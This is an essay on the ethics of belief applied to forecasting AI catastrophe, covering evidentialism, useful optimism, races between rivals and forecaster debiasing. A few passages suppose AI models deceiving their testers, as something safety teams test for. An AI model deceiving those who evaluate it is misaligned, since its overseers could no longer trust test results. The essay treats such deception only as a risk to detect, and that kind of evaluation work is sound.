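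*Optimism, Agency, and Success* (Bortolotti, 2018) reviews psychological evidence for and against the benefits of optimism. In one study, students with an inflated view of their academic ability felt better at first, but their self-esteem and interest in their studies gradually fell, and they performed no better than realistic students. In another, men with HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men without HIV, and this optimism was associated with healthier habits, though the habits may have come first.

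Bortolotti argues that the benefits of an optimistic belief depend on whether it supports agency, not on how far it departs from reality. Agency includes people's sense that they are competent and that their goals are desirable and attainable. Optimism does harm when it makes people feel invulnerable. A researcher who believes "my work could make AI safer" has a reason to keep working, and would lose it by coming to believe "AI will be safe anyway."

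### Requiring more evidence before giving up

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defended a more moderate view in a 2019 paper on grit, the capacity to persevere with long and difficult projects. They argued that people pursuing such projects may reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before concluding that they will fail. Setbacks are common even in projects that eventually succeed, so someone who reacted strongly to each one would rarely finish anything difficult.

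Suppose, for example, that a researcher thinks a new method of controlling AI has a 50% chance of working. Each failed experiment is more likely if the method is hopeless, but it is unclear how much more. If an observer thinks each failure is twice as likely when the method is hopeless, the observer's estimate falls to 11% after three failures. If 1.4 times as likely is also reasonable, the researcher can use that figure instead, and her estimate falls only to about 27%. After ten failures, even her estimate is about 3%, so her perseverance has a limit.

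This view departs less from evidentialism than Equal Treatment does, because the evidence has to allow the researcher's reading. It is also easiest to accept when the person who perseveres would suffer most of the harm from being wrong. The shipowner was pursuing a difficult goal too, but if he had demanded extra evidence before giving up on his ship, the emigrants would have borne the risk.

### The evidentialist case

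In *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, the philosopher Nishi Shah (2006) thinks James successfully answered Clifford's moral argument, and offers another that does not depend on whether beliefs do harm. It starts from a feature of deliberation he calls transparency, which is that when people ask themselves whether to believe something, they end up asking whether it is true. To decide whether to believe that it is snowing, for example, they look outside. Likewise, a forecaster cannot settle whether to believe that the risk is 2% by reflecting that believing it would help her sleep.

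Shah then argues that something can be a reason for a person to believe a claim only if it could move them towards believing it when they deliberate. The benefits of a belief cannot do this, so they are not reasons for it. He explains transparency by saying that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct only if it is true. Wishes can still influence beliefs, but only while the person does not acknowledge them. This fits Kunda's finding that people who reason towards a conclusion they want still feel objective.

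Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, replies that such arguments set so high a standard for what counts as a reason that it would also rule out practical reasons for action, which both sides accept. Dular and Fortier tried to explain transparency through evolution instead of the concept of belief. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*, objects that their explanation either gives truth an implausible role in determining what people believe or repeats a view they reject.

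Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, distinguishes what causes a belief from what it is based on. One way to find out what a belief is based on is to ask what would make the person give it up. Kelly imagines an agnostic who decides that believing in God would be useful, immerses herself in religious life and comes to believe. A despot then seizes power and persecutes believers. Her belief is now harmful, but she typically still holds it, so she did not base it on its usefulness.

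A safety researcher could read only reassuring papers for the sake of her morale and come to believe that the risk of AI catastrophe is 2%. If she later moves to a job where the number no longer affects her morale, she will probably still believe it, because her belief now rests on the papers. Kelly concludes that the benefits of a belief can help cause it but cannot make it rational. He says his argument shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the question. Rinard argues that beliefs can be based on considerations other than evidence.

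Kelly does allow people's wishes to affect what they investigate. A parent too worried to sleep may phone to check that a child has arrived safely, and this involves no self-deception. Someone could even investigate only unwelcome possibilities as a policy, and so end up with more welcome beliefs without ever misjudging the evidence.

A numerical example shows how far this can go. A researcher troubled by a 5% risk runs a test that will leave her estimate at either 1% or 25%. If 5% was reasonable, she should expect the comforting result five times out of six, since

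5/6 × 1% + 1/6 × 25% = 5%

She will therefore probably feel better, but she does not lower her estimate on average, and she must accept an estimate of 25% if the test goes badly.

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi (2005) distinguishes evidence from benefits by the question each helps to answer. Suppose you will die unless you testify convincingly that the butler committed a crime, and you are a terrible liar. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, so it is a reason for the content of the belief. The danger to your life bears on whether it would be good to believe he did it, which makes it a reason for being in the state of believing. If the danger convinces you, you will conclude that it would be good to believe he is guilty, but you will not yet believe that he is.

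A forecaster might consider that new tools can detect deceptive models, which bears on how likely a catastrophe is, or that a lower estimate would help her work, which bears on whether that estimate would be good to have. Hieronymi agrees that the second kind of consideration counts in favour of a belief, but calls it the wrong kind of reason because accepting it does not amount to believing. A pragmatist can accept this distinction and still say, as Rinard does of the miners, that having the belief is what matters.

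Maguire and Woods, in *The Game of Belief*, accept both a specifically epistemic standard for correct beliefs and practical reasons that bear on what to believe. Similarly, a chess player can know which move is best by the standards of chess and have a good reason to play a worse one so that a child can win. Someone who holds this view could admit that a comforting 2% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is incorrect by the standards of forecasting and still recommend believing it.

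### The researcher who needs morale

The two sides disagree most about people whose estimates mainly affect themselves. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a 30% chance of AI catastrophe, but she would work better if she believed the chance was 10%. An evidentialist would say that she should believe 30%, though she might have good reason to take a break from reading about AI risk. On Rinard's view, she should believe 10% if she can and the benefits exceed the harms.

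She may not need to believe the lower number. Someone who thought the risk was 30% and that good research could reduce it to 25% would have a better reason to work than someone who thought it was 10% whatever anyone did. The belief that supports her agency, in Bortolotti's sense, is that her work can make a difference. She might also stay motivated by hoping for success without believing it is likely. Rioux (2022) argues in *Hope as a Source of Grit* that hope can sustain perseverance partly by guiding what people pay attention to.

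Clifford's warning that beliefs don't stay private applies to her too, because she will use her estimate to choose projects, advise students and answer surveys. If she adopts 10% to protect her morale, she won't have a second, accurate number to give anyone who asks. To know that the lower estimate does more good than harm, she would also need an accurate view of the risk, which she is trying to avoid.

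### The adviser whose number others act on

Shading an estimate is harder to defend when other people will act on it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50. With a probability p of suffering the loss, the precaution is worth taking if

50p > 1, which means p > 2%

An adviser whose evidence supports a 5% risk believes and reports 1% because it is more comfortable. The government then declines a precaution it should have taken. It saves 1 but accepts an expected loss of 2.5, so other people are worse off by 1.5 on average because the adviser chose the comfortable belief.

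The table also includes the opposite error, in which an adviser raises an estimate from 1% to 5% to make people act. The expected cost is the price of the precaution if the government takes it, and the average loss if it does not.

| Evidence supports | Adviser reports | Precaution taken? | Expected cost | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 1% | No | 2.5 | 1.5 |
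| 1% | 1% | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 5% | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |

Optimism does more harm than pessimism here only because 5% is further from the 2% threshold than 1% is. If the precaution cost 2, the threshold would be 4%, and the same errors would lead to a loss of 1.5 from pessimism and 0.5 from optimism.

A pragmatist need not approve of the adviser's optimism. Equal Treatment applies the principles that govern action to belief, and most theories of right action count harm to other people. If the adviser's peace of mind is worth 0.2, it does not justify an expected harm of 1.5, and still less if a hundred such decisions rely on the same number. The shipowner's comfort was worth far less than the emigrants' lives, so this kind of pragmatist would condemn him too.

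Lowering the estimate from 5% to 3% would not have changed this decision, but advisers rarely know every decision that their numbers will influence. Suppose that the loss is always 50 but precautions vary in cost, so that thresholds are spread evenly between zero and 10%. If the evidence supports p and the adviser reports a lower number q, anyone with a threshold between q and p will wrongly decline. They make up a share (p − q)/0.1 of the decision-makers, and their average avoidable loss is 50(p − q)/2. Multiplying the two gives the average harm per decision:

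250(p − q)²

Reporting 4% instead of 5% therefore causes a loss of 0.025 per decision, and reporting 1% causes a loss of 0.4, or 16 times as much. In the simplified model of comforting beliefs, the believer suffers the harm and so has some reason to limit their optimism, but an adviser may never notice the harm to others.

### Useful pessimism

Pessimism can have benefits too. An inflated estimate may win support for precautions or motivate a researcher to prepare for the worst, and a pragmatist who accepts optimism because it is useful has to give these benefits equal consideration. A private habit of expecting failure may be harmless, but an adviser who raises a 1% estimate to 5% for the public's own good does the public needless harm, for instance by delaying a medical technology that would have saved lives.

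People can often get the benefits of pessimism without believing it. Kelly gives the example of an unlikely event that will be disastrous unless people prepare for it. When they plan, they may suppose that it will happen, and whether this is rational depends on what the supposition achieves. Supposing something for its benefits is unproblematic because it does not commit anyone to its truth.

A safety team could suppose that a new model is trying to deceive its testers, and design the tests accordingly, while putting the probability of such deception at 3%. Another team could work as though its method will succeed while putting the chance of success at 20%. Both teams would have to keep these suppositions out of their forecasts. Rinard points out that some benefits, such as the patient's recovery, may require real belief rather than supposition.

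### Where values can enter

A forecaster who reports only what the evidence supports may seem to be ignoring how terrible extinction would be. Philosophers of science discuss this worry as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. To accept one, a scientist must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal ingredient should require more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

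Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so people can use the same probability for both decisions, but not the same verdict of "safe".

In the threshold example, the government should act if p is greater than c/L, where c is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. A person's values should affect c and L. Someone who thinks the loss is four times as bad, at 200, should act when p is above 0.5% instead of 2%. They can be far more cautious without changing p, and a listener can see exactly where they differ from a less cautious colleague.

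Stakes may also affect what people should believe outright. Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, distinguishes pragmatism, on which practical considerations can be reasons for belief, from pragmatic encroachment, on which they affect belief in other ways, such as by raising the amount of evidence a person needs. An engineer might need more evidence to believe that a model is safe if it will run a hospital than if it will run a game. Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, defends a pragmatist alternative. On either view, the engineer can report the same probability of failure for the same task in both settings and accept less risk in the hospital.

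Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so has still judged that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. A person can be 5% confident of rain without first concluding that "5%" is correct.

Values can still affect a probability through earlier choices about the evidence. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk when they classify ambiguous data, such as slides of rat liver that may or may not show a tumour. Testers of AI models have the same problem. If 4 of 200 conversations clearly show deception and 16 more are borderline, the rate could be from 2% to 10%. A tester who fears missing a danger may count the borderline cases, while one who fears a false alarm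 may leave them out. Publishing both counts shows readers how much the rate depends on that choice.

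## When optimism or pessimism changes the outcome

The case for optimism is strongest when a belief can affect the event it is about, because the optimist may then turn out to be right. Clifford's shipowner was not in this position, since trusting his ship could not make it seaworthy.

### The mountain climber

William James gave the classic example in "The Sentiment of Rationality". A climber in the Alps can escape his position only by a terrible leap. He has never attempted anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. In the passage, which Lee (1999) reproduces in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, hope and confidence steady the climber's feet and make the leap possible. If he doubts himself instead, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James's conclusion appears in *Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)*: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself".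 The doubter's expectation also comes true, because his doubt leads him to fall.

To put this generally, let q be the chance of success that people believe in, and f(q) the chance they actually have when they believe it. A belief is consistent with the evidence when

q = f(q)

Suppose the climber has a 90% chance of landing safely if he thinks he will probably succeed, and a 20% chance if he thinks he will probably fail. If he believes his chance is 90% or 20%, his estimate will be correct. If he believes it is 60%, his estimate will be too low, because thinking he will probably succeed makes his chance 90%.

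Most forecasts have only one consistent answer. The chance of rain tomorrow, for example, is the same whatever anyone thinks. A belief can also raise the chance of success without being accurate. Suppose a researcher's confidence helps a little, so that believing the chance of success is q makes the real chance f(q) = 0.2 + 0.4q. The only consistent belief is then one-third. Believing 90% would raise the real chance to 56%, which might be worth having, but the researcher would still be far too optimistic. Two different beliefs can both be consistent only if the real chance rises as much as the belief does between them, as it does for the climber between 20% and 90%.

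The climber also has no other way down and risks only his own life. An AI company that feels sure it can control a dangerous system can usually wait instead of going ahead, and if it is wrong, people outside the company will die too.

### Trust between rivals

Expectations affect the outcome more when success depends on people acting together. In *The Will to Believe*, James describes a few robbers who loot a whole train of individually brave passengers. The robbers can count on one another, but each passenger fears being shot for resisting before anyone else joins in. If every passenger expected the whole carriage to resist with them, they all would, and nobody would try to rob trains.

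Two countries deciding whether to hold back from building dangerous AI may be in a similar position. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both hold back if each thinks the other's restraint is less than 50% likely, and an 80% chance if each thinks it is more than 50% likely. The same two countries, with the same technology, could then settle on an estimate of either 10% or 80% and be right. Optimism still has a limit, because if both estimated 95%, the real chance would be only 80%.

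Whether AI development has this structure is disputed. Many people call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust cannot help. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that this is true only if the danger is small. In its model, nothing happens if both sides hold back. If they race, each is equally likely to win, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. But there is a probability d that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both sides lose D. Racing against a rival who has stopped is therefore worth

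(1 − d)W − dD

When this is negative, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

These payoffs also determine how much trust a side needs. If t is its trust in the other, holding back is the better choice when

t > (1 − d)W / (dD)

The table assumes that catastrophe is 18 times as bad as winning is good.

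| Chance that the winner loses control | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 6% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 8% |

Pessimism about the technology thus makes cooperation easier, because a government that fears AI more needs less trust in its rival. Fear of defeat has the opposite effect. With d at 10%, the trust needed rises from 50% to 67% if losing the race is three times as bad as winning is good, and to 90% if losing is as bad as catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states would race even if catastrophe were likely, because they see certain defeat as worse. In this model, that fear makes the necessary trust very hard to reach, but it gives a state no reason to race against a rival it knows has stopped.

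In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two countries, one of which may be ahead in AI, and find four possible situations. Trust decides the outcome only in the first. Regardless of trust, both countries race in the second and both pause in the third. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. A leader that relied on optimism in this fourth situation would lose. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the risk they perceive, and think this perceived risk is rising.

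Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that supporters of racing accept. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also makes war between great powers more likely. States that put survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate, and the main obstacle is a lack of trust.

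### Häggström's two kinds of pessimism

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, asked whether excessive optimism or pessimism does more harm. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (Häggström, 2024), he grants that both can be dangerous, because optimists may press on recklessly with unsafe technology and pessimists may give up trying to make things better. His answer depends on whether people doubt that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment or that humanity can collectively decide not to build an AI that might wipe it out, a distinction he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

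Undue pessimism about a collective decision to hold back can be self-fulfilling, because a company or country that believes its rivals will not hold back has less reason to hold back itself. Häggström considers this much more lethal than equally undue pessimism about the technical problem. He accepts that despair could discourage alignment researchers too, but expects many to continue because the problem is useful to solve and among the most interesting questions anyone can ask.

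Confidence might do more harm than despair in technical work. Suppose researchers who feel sure of success take less care, so that the chance of making AI safe is 0.9 − 0.4q, where q is their own estimate of that chance. The real chance is then 54% if they believe 90%, and 86% if they believe 10%. Both estimates are wrong, because only an estimate of about 64% matches the chance it produces. A pragmatist who cared only about success would have to recommend believing that success is impossible, since that belief gives the highest chance. The formula surely fails at that extreme, where people would stop working, but it shows that optimism need not be the more useful belief.

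This distinction explains why Häggström came to defend Yudkowsky's gloomy public statements. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity had little chance of surviving AI, Häggström thought Yudkowsky should have shown more humility, because hearing this from the founder of their field could demoralise safety researchers. He changed his mind after seeing a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famously hard problem in computer science) in between. Nobody knows where alignment falls on this scale, and people need to know to choose the right kind of work.

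If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, his frankness helps others see that. If he kept quiet, he would support a less pessimistic consensus, which might lead a developer to release an AI that looked safe in the laboratory but was not. Häggström finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but thinks people can only ask an expert to give his own judgment.

Häggström is much harder on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose long 2024 report, *Situational Awareness*, urged the United States to race ahead. He admired the report's account of the AI companies but objected that Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment and extremely pessimistic about cooperation. Aschenbrenner ruled out the possibility that China's leaders might hold back unless a clearly superior America forced them to. Someone who holds both beliefs will see little danger in racing and little reason to negotiate.

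A reader replied under the post that Aschenbrenner need not think China's leaders are indifferent to the end of the world. They may want to avoid it and still race, because they fear falling permanently behind and cannot easily check whether a rival is cheating. Aschenbrenner also presented his main claim as a prediction of what governments will do, not a recommendation. Häggström answered that he had little evidence about China's intentions either way, so certainty was unjustified. He added that a party nervous about the power of its own technology companies might not want an AI that could displace its leader.

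The reply creates a difficulty, because if Yudkowsky should state his honest judgment however discouraging it is, Aschenbrenner should be free to state his too. Häggström can consistently object that Aschenbrenner is more certain than his arguments justify, but that is an ordinary objection about evidence. The self-fulfilling effect makes overconfidence more harmful, but it doesn't make it more likely that Aschenbrenner is overconfident.

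### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. If it is instead a stag hunt, in which each party would prefer to slow down if it expected the others to do the same, the signatures could help by raising that expectation.

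John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An engineer who thinks only her own company is worried will expect its rivals to race, but she may change her mind after seeing that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division have signed. A model from RAND, a policy research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Still, signers give up much less by asking for coordination than they would by stopping.

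In September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the opposite forecast. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Because Bessent is a member of the government, his statement also signals to China that America is unlikely to stop, which gives China a reason to continue. He may be right about China, but a race between the two countries would not prove it, because two countries that were each willing to stop would also race if neither trusted the other to stop. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly argues that Americans weaken international law by treating it as already dead.

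Dario Amodei has taken a mixed position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. In November it also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals who can verify each other's restraint can base their trust on evidence instead of having to assume it at the start.

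Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Häggström's argument implies that an influential person who says a pause is infeasible may help to make it so. Whether a pause is undesirable is a separate disagreement about the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and more trust between rivals would only partly resolve it.

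### Whether the climber defeats evidentialism

The climber seems to be a counterexample to evidentialism. He has no evidence that he will succeed, yet it would be absurd to tell him not to believe it. The philosopher David Velleman developed the idea in an account of intention, which Holton summarises in *Free Will XV*. On this account, someone who intends to walk home believes that she will, and the belief makes itself true. She could just as correctly have believed that she would take the bus. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs and Doxastic Voluntarism in contemporary epistemology* explains that practical reasons may break the tie because the evidence is neutral until she forms a belief.

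Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that Velleman confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. Suppose a person will become a millionaire if and only if she believes she will. She knows that either belief would be true once she held it, but she can't infer from this which one *is* true. The two rivals are in the same position. They can work out from the equation that either 10% or 80% would be accurate if they believed it, but not which one is accurate.

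Antill criticises only Velleman's argument and leaves other defences of self-fulfilling belief open. Antill (2016) had offered one in a dissertation, arguing that when a belief will make itself true, people should believe whatever would be best if true. On that account, the fact that an outcome would be good can be genuine evidence that it will happen.

An evidentialist can answer more simply that a belief's effect on the outcome is evidence. If a climber knows that confidence would give him a 90% chance of surviving, and notices that he is confident, he has good evidence that his chance is 90%. He never has to hold a belief that his evidence contradicts. But just before he becomes confident, his evidence supports only conditional claims about what each belief would lead to. Evidentialism then permits either belief and cannot recommend the one more likely to save his life. This problem is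 narrow, because it arises only when more than one belief would be accurate if held, and only for people whose own beliefs affect the outcome.

An analyst outside both governments has no such freedom. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the rivals' trust will rise above one half, she should put the chance of mutual restraint at

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

If the rivals shared her estimate, their trust would be below one half and the real chance would be 10%, so they could not consistently hold it. The estimate is correct for her, and wanting the rivals to cooperate gives her no reason to say 80%.

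In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) gives a different argument against evidentialism, one that does not require the belief to guarantee its own truth. A smoker decides to quit, knowing that most people need several attempts, often eight to ten. Believing that she will succeed goes against the evidence, but if she believes that she will probably fail, her decision hardly seems serious, and it is unclear why she would move her dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. Marušić concludes that when an action is up to us and it is rational to decide on it, we should believe that we will do it. The smoker's doctor should still use the statistics to predict whether she will quit.

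The head of an AI company could apply Marušić's argument to a promise to stop if its models became too dangerous. The promise would be insincere if the person making it expected to break it. But the argument covers only what a person can commit to doing. Marušić explains in 3:16 AM's *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith* that an action can be difficult and still be entirely up to us, but not if it is impossible. A chief executive cannot decide whether an alignment method will work or whether a foreign government will keep its word, so the argument doesn't justify lowering a p(doom) that depends on such things.

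### Private credences and public forecasts

One forecaster's private estimate usually affects only that person's own choices. Even in the coordination example, one person's optimism does not bring about the 80% outcome, because the rivals must trust each other. If only one government trusts the other, it will hold back while its rival races.

A public forecast can affect what happens, though not always in the way the forecaster wants. A warning may lead to precautions that prevent the harm, and the forecaster will then seem to have exaggerated. Warnings may also attract investment and rivalry. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned of imminent, world-changing AI helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. This is his opinion, and nobody has measured whether the warnings had that effect.

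Influential forecasters can handle these effects by stating what their forecast depends on. An expert might say that the risk is 20% without new precautions and 10% with them, or that mutual restraint has an 80% chance if trust exceeds one half and a 10% chance otherwise. Listeners then learn that their conduct matters, and the expert does not have to feign more hope or fear than the evidence warrants. If experts instead announced 80% to create trust, listeners who noticed would stop treating their forecasts as evidence.

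### Hope and working assumptions

People can get much of the benefit of optimism without changing their probability estimates. To hope for an outcome, a person only has to want it and think it possible. In a 2013 book on hope, Adrienne Martin compares two cancer patients who enter a drug trial knowing that their chance of a cure is below 1%. Both want to be cured and give the same odds, but only one has high hopes. In Martin's view, hopeful people also treat the chance as good enough to justify planning around the outcome, imagining it and taking comfort in it.

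*Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, by an Anthropic employee, lists encouraging facts to counter despair among safety researchers, while maintaining that the danger is urgent. Readers should revise their estimates if a fact is new to them, but they can also take encouragement from facts they had already counted.

Philip Pettit described a stronger kind of hope in 2004. A person facing poor or changeable odds may resolve to act as if the outcome were likely, so that bad news does not drain their energy. This is close to what philosophers call acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for decisions without necessarily believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen's example is a lawyer who accepts a client's innocence for the trial while privately believing the client guilty. Michael Bratman pointed out that acceptance can vary with the task. Someone planning a building project may assume that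 costs will be at the top of the estimated range, but would not bet that they will.

Acceptance suits the coordination problem well because rivals respond to what negotiators do and cannot observe what they believe. Negotiators who put the chance of mutual restraint at 31% can still draft a treaty, offer inspections and pause for six weeks on the assumption that the other side may reciprocate. If these steps raise trust above one half, they achieve what belief would have achieved. The negotiators also keep an accurate estimate, which they need to decide how much verification to demand and when to give up. Marušić rejects acceptance as a substitute for belief when people make promises, so a government may need to believe in its own commitment, though not in its rival's.

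In 2017, Häggström called it rational to act on the "working assumption" that a good future may depend on what people do. Amodei likewise rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Neither statement implies that the chance is small, and someone who puts it at 50% can accept both.

Acting on a hopeful assumption can be as dangerous as believing it. If the shipowner had privately put the chance of sinking at 10% but sent the emigrants to sea as if the ship were sound, they would still have drowned. Developers should therefore base the decision to release a powerful model on their actual estimate of the risk.

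## Correcting the individual forecaster

Psychologists have tested several techniques that forecasters can use on their own to correct their estimates. Most of the tests used questions about common events whose outcomes were soon known, so a technique that works in a forecasting tournament may not help a developer estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

### An hour of training

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, sponsored a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning team ran in the first two years. The team randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to start from how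 often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Scenario training taught them to imagine more futures and to avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is worst. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

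Training made forecasts slightly better. Among people who worked alone in the first year, those without training had an average score of 0.44 (lower is better) on forecasts from a question's first week, and those with probability training averaged 0.40. In the last week the averages were 0.31 and 0.29. The team later analysed all four years and estimated that probability training, which took less than an hour, improved forecasts by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used, and those who reported comparing the event with similar past events were more accurate.

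The benefit of training is less certain for newcomers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newcomers to each season in the last three years of the tournament. The 214 with training and the 199 without it differed in accuracy by only 0.01 standard deviations. Training changed how people reasoned, since their written explanations used more facts and statistics, but it didn't reliably improve their forecasts. The earlier analyses also counted people who returned for further seasons, so both results can be right.

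The gains may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores. The designers needed questions with quick answers and never meant the tournament to test judgments of rare disasters. Errors near zero also barely change the Brier score. If the evidence supports 1%, a forecaster who says 5% can expect a score only 0.003 worse, while training improved first-week scores by 0.04. Trained forecasters could therefore still have overestimated the probability of rare events fivefold with little effect on their scores.

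It is also unclear which past events resemble an AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argues that none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That may go too far, since past extinctions are evidence of how hard it is to wipe out a widespread species. But forecasters can follow their training to start from a comparison and still choose a convenient one. Comparing AI with earlier technologies gives a starting estimate near zero, while comparing it with the arrival of humans among large mammals gives a much higher one.

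### Looking for one's own bias

Warning people about bias is easier than training them, but less effective. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. When given descriptions of various biases, participants rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how the tendency to do so could have affected their ratings. Most still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

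People who look for bias in their own judgments will often find only reasons for them. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check 55,463 explanations from the tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. The model detected signs of political preference in fewer than 1% of the explanations, and signs of positive emotion in fewer than 1%. Some forecasters probably had no such feelings, but others may have had them and still written a sober explanation.

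A forecaster who accepts that motives may have biased her estimate still doesn't know whether to raise or lower it. An employee of an AI company may have one motive to be calm about catastrophe and another to be worried. If she doubles her odds of catastrophe to correct for the first, she may be adding to the bias from the second.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that many biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Some were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite result. This specific instruction reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Babcock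 and colleagues gave their students a similar instruction, and those who listed the weaknesses in their own case predicted the judge's award with much less bias toward their own side.

Suppose a team finds no deception in 200 conversations with a new model. Before accepting the result, the team could ask how they would have judged the test if it had found ten deceptive conversations. If they would have questioned the prompts or rerun the test, they should do so now. A campaigner who welcomes an alarming result can ask how they would have judged the same test if the result had been reassuring. This counters the habit of repeating only the tests with unwelcome results, and people can do it without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen.

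A forecaster who considers the opposite need not rate the two imagined studies equally, because a surprising result is a legitimate reason to trust a study somewhat less, as the example of the optimist and the pessimist showed. But the forecaster should list the same faults in the method for both. Considering the opposite can also turn into inventing a vivid story, which may raise an estimate for no good reason. A sceptic would do better to list reasons why control might fail than to picture the end of the world, and a pessimist should list reasons why it might succeed.

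### Percentages and one-in-X answers

Changing the format of the answer has moved estimates of extinction risk much further than any motive has moved an estimate in an experiment. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its 2022 tournament, includes this result. Besides the tournament's specialists and superforecasters, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, who first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) or a random newborn becoming American president (1 in 10 million), and then gave their estimates as a "1 in X" chance.

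| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second, for AI, by a factor of 600,000. In log-odds, the fall for AI is 13.3, as wide as the range of the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI. The fall is also more than forty times the gap between debaters who had just taken sides.

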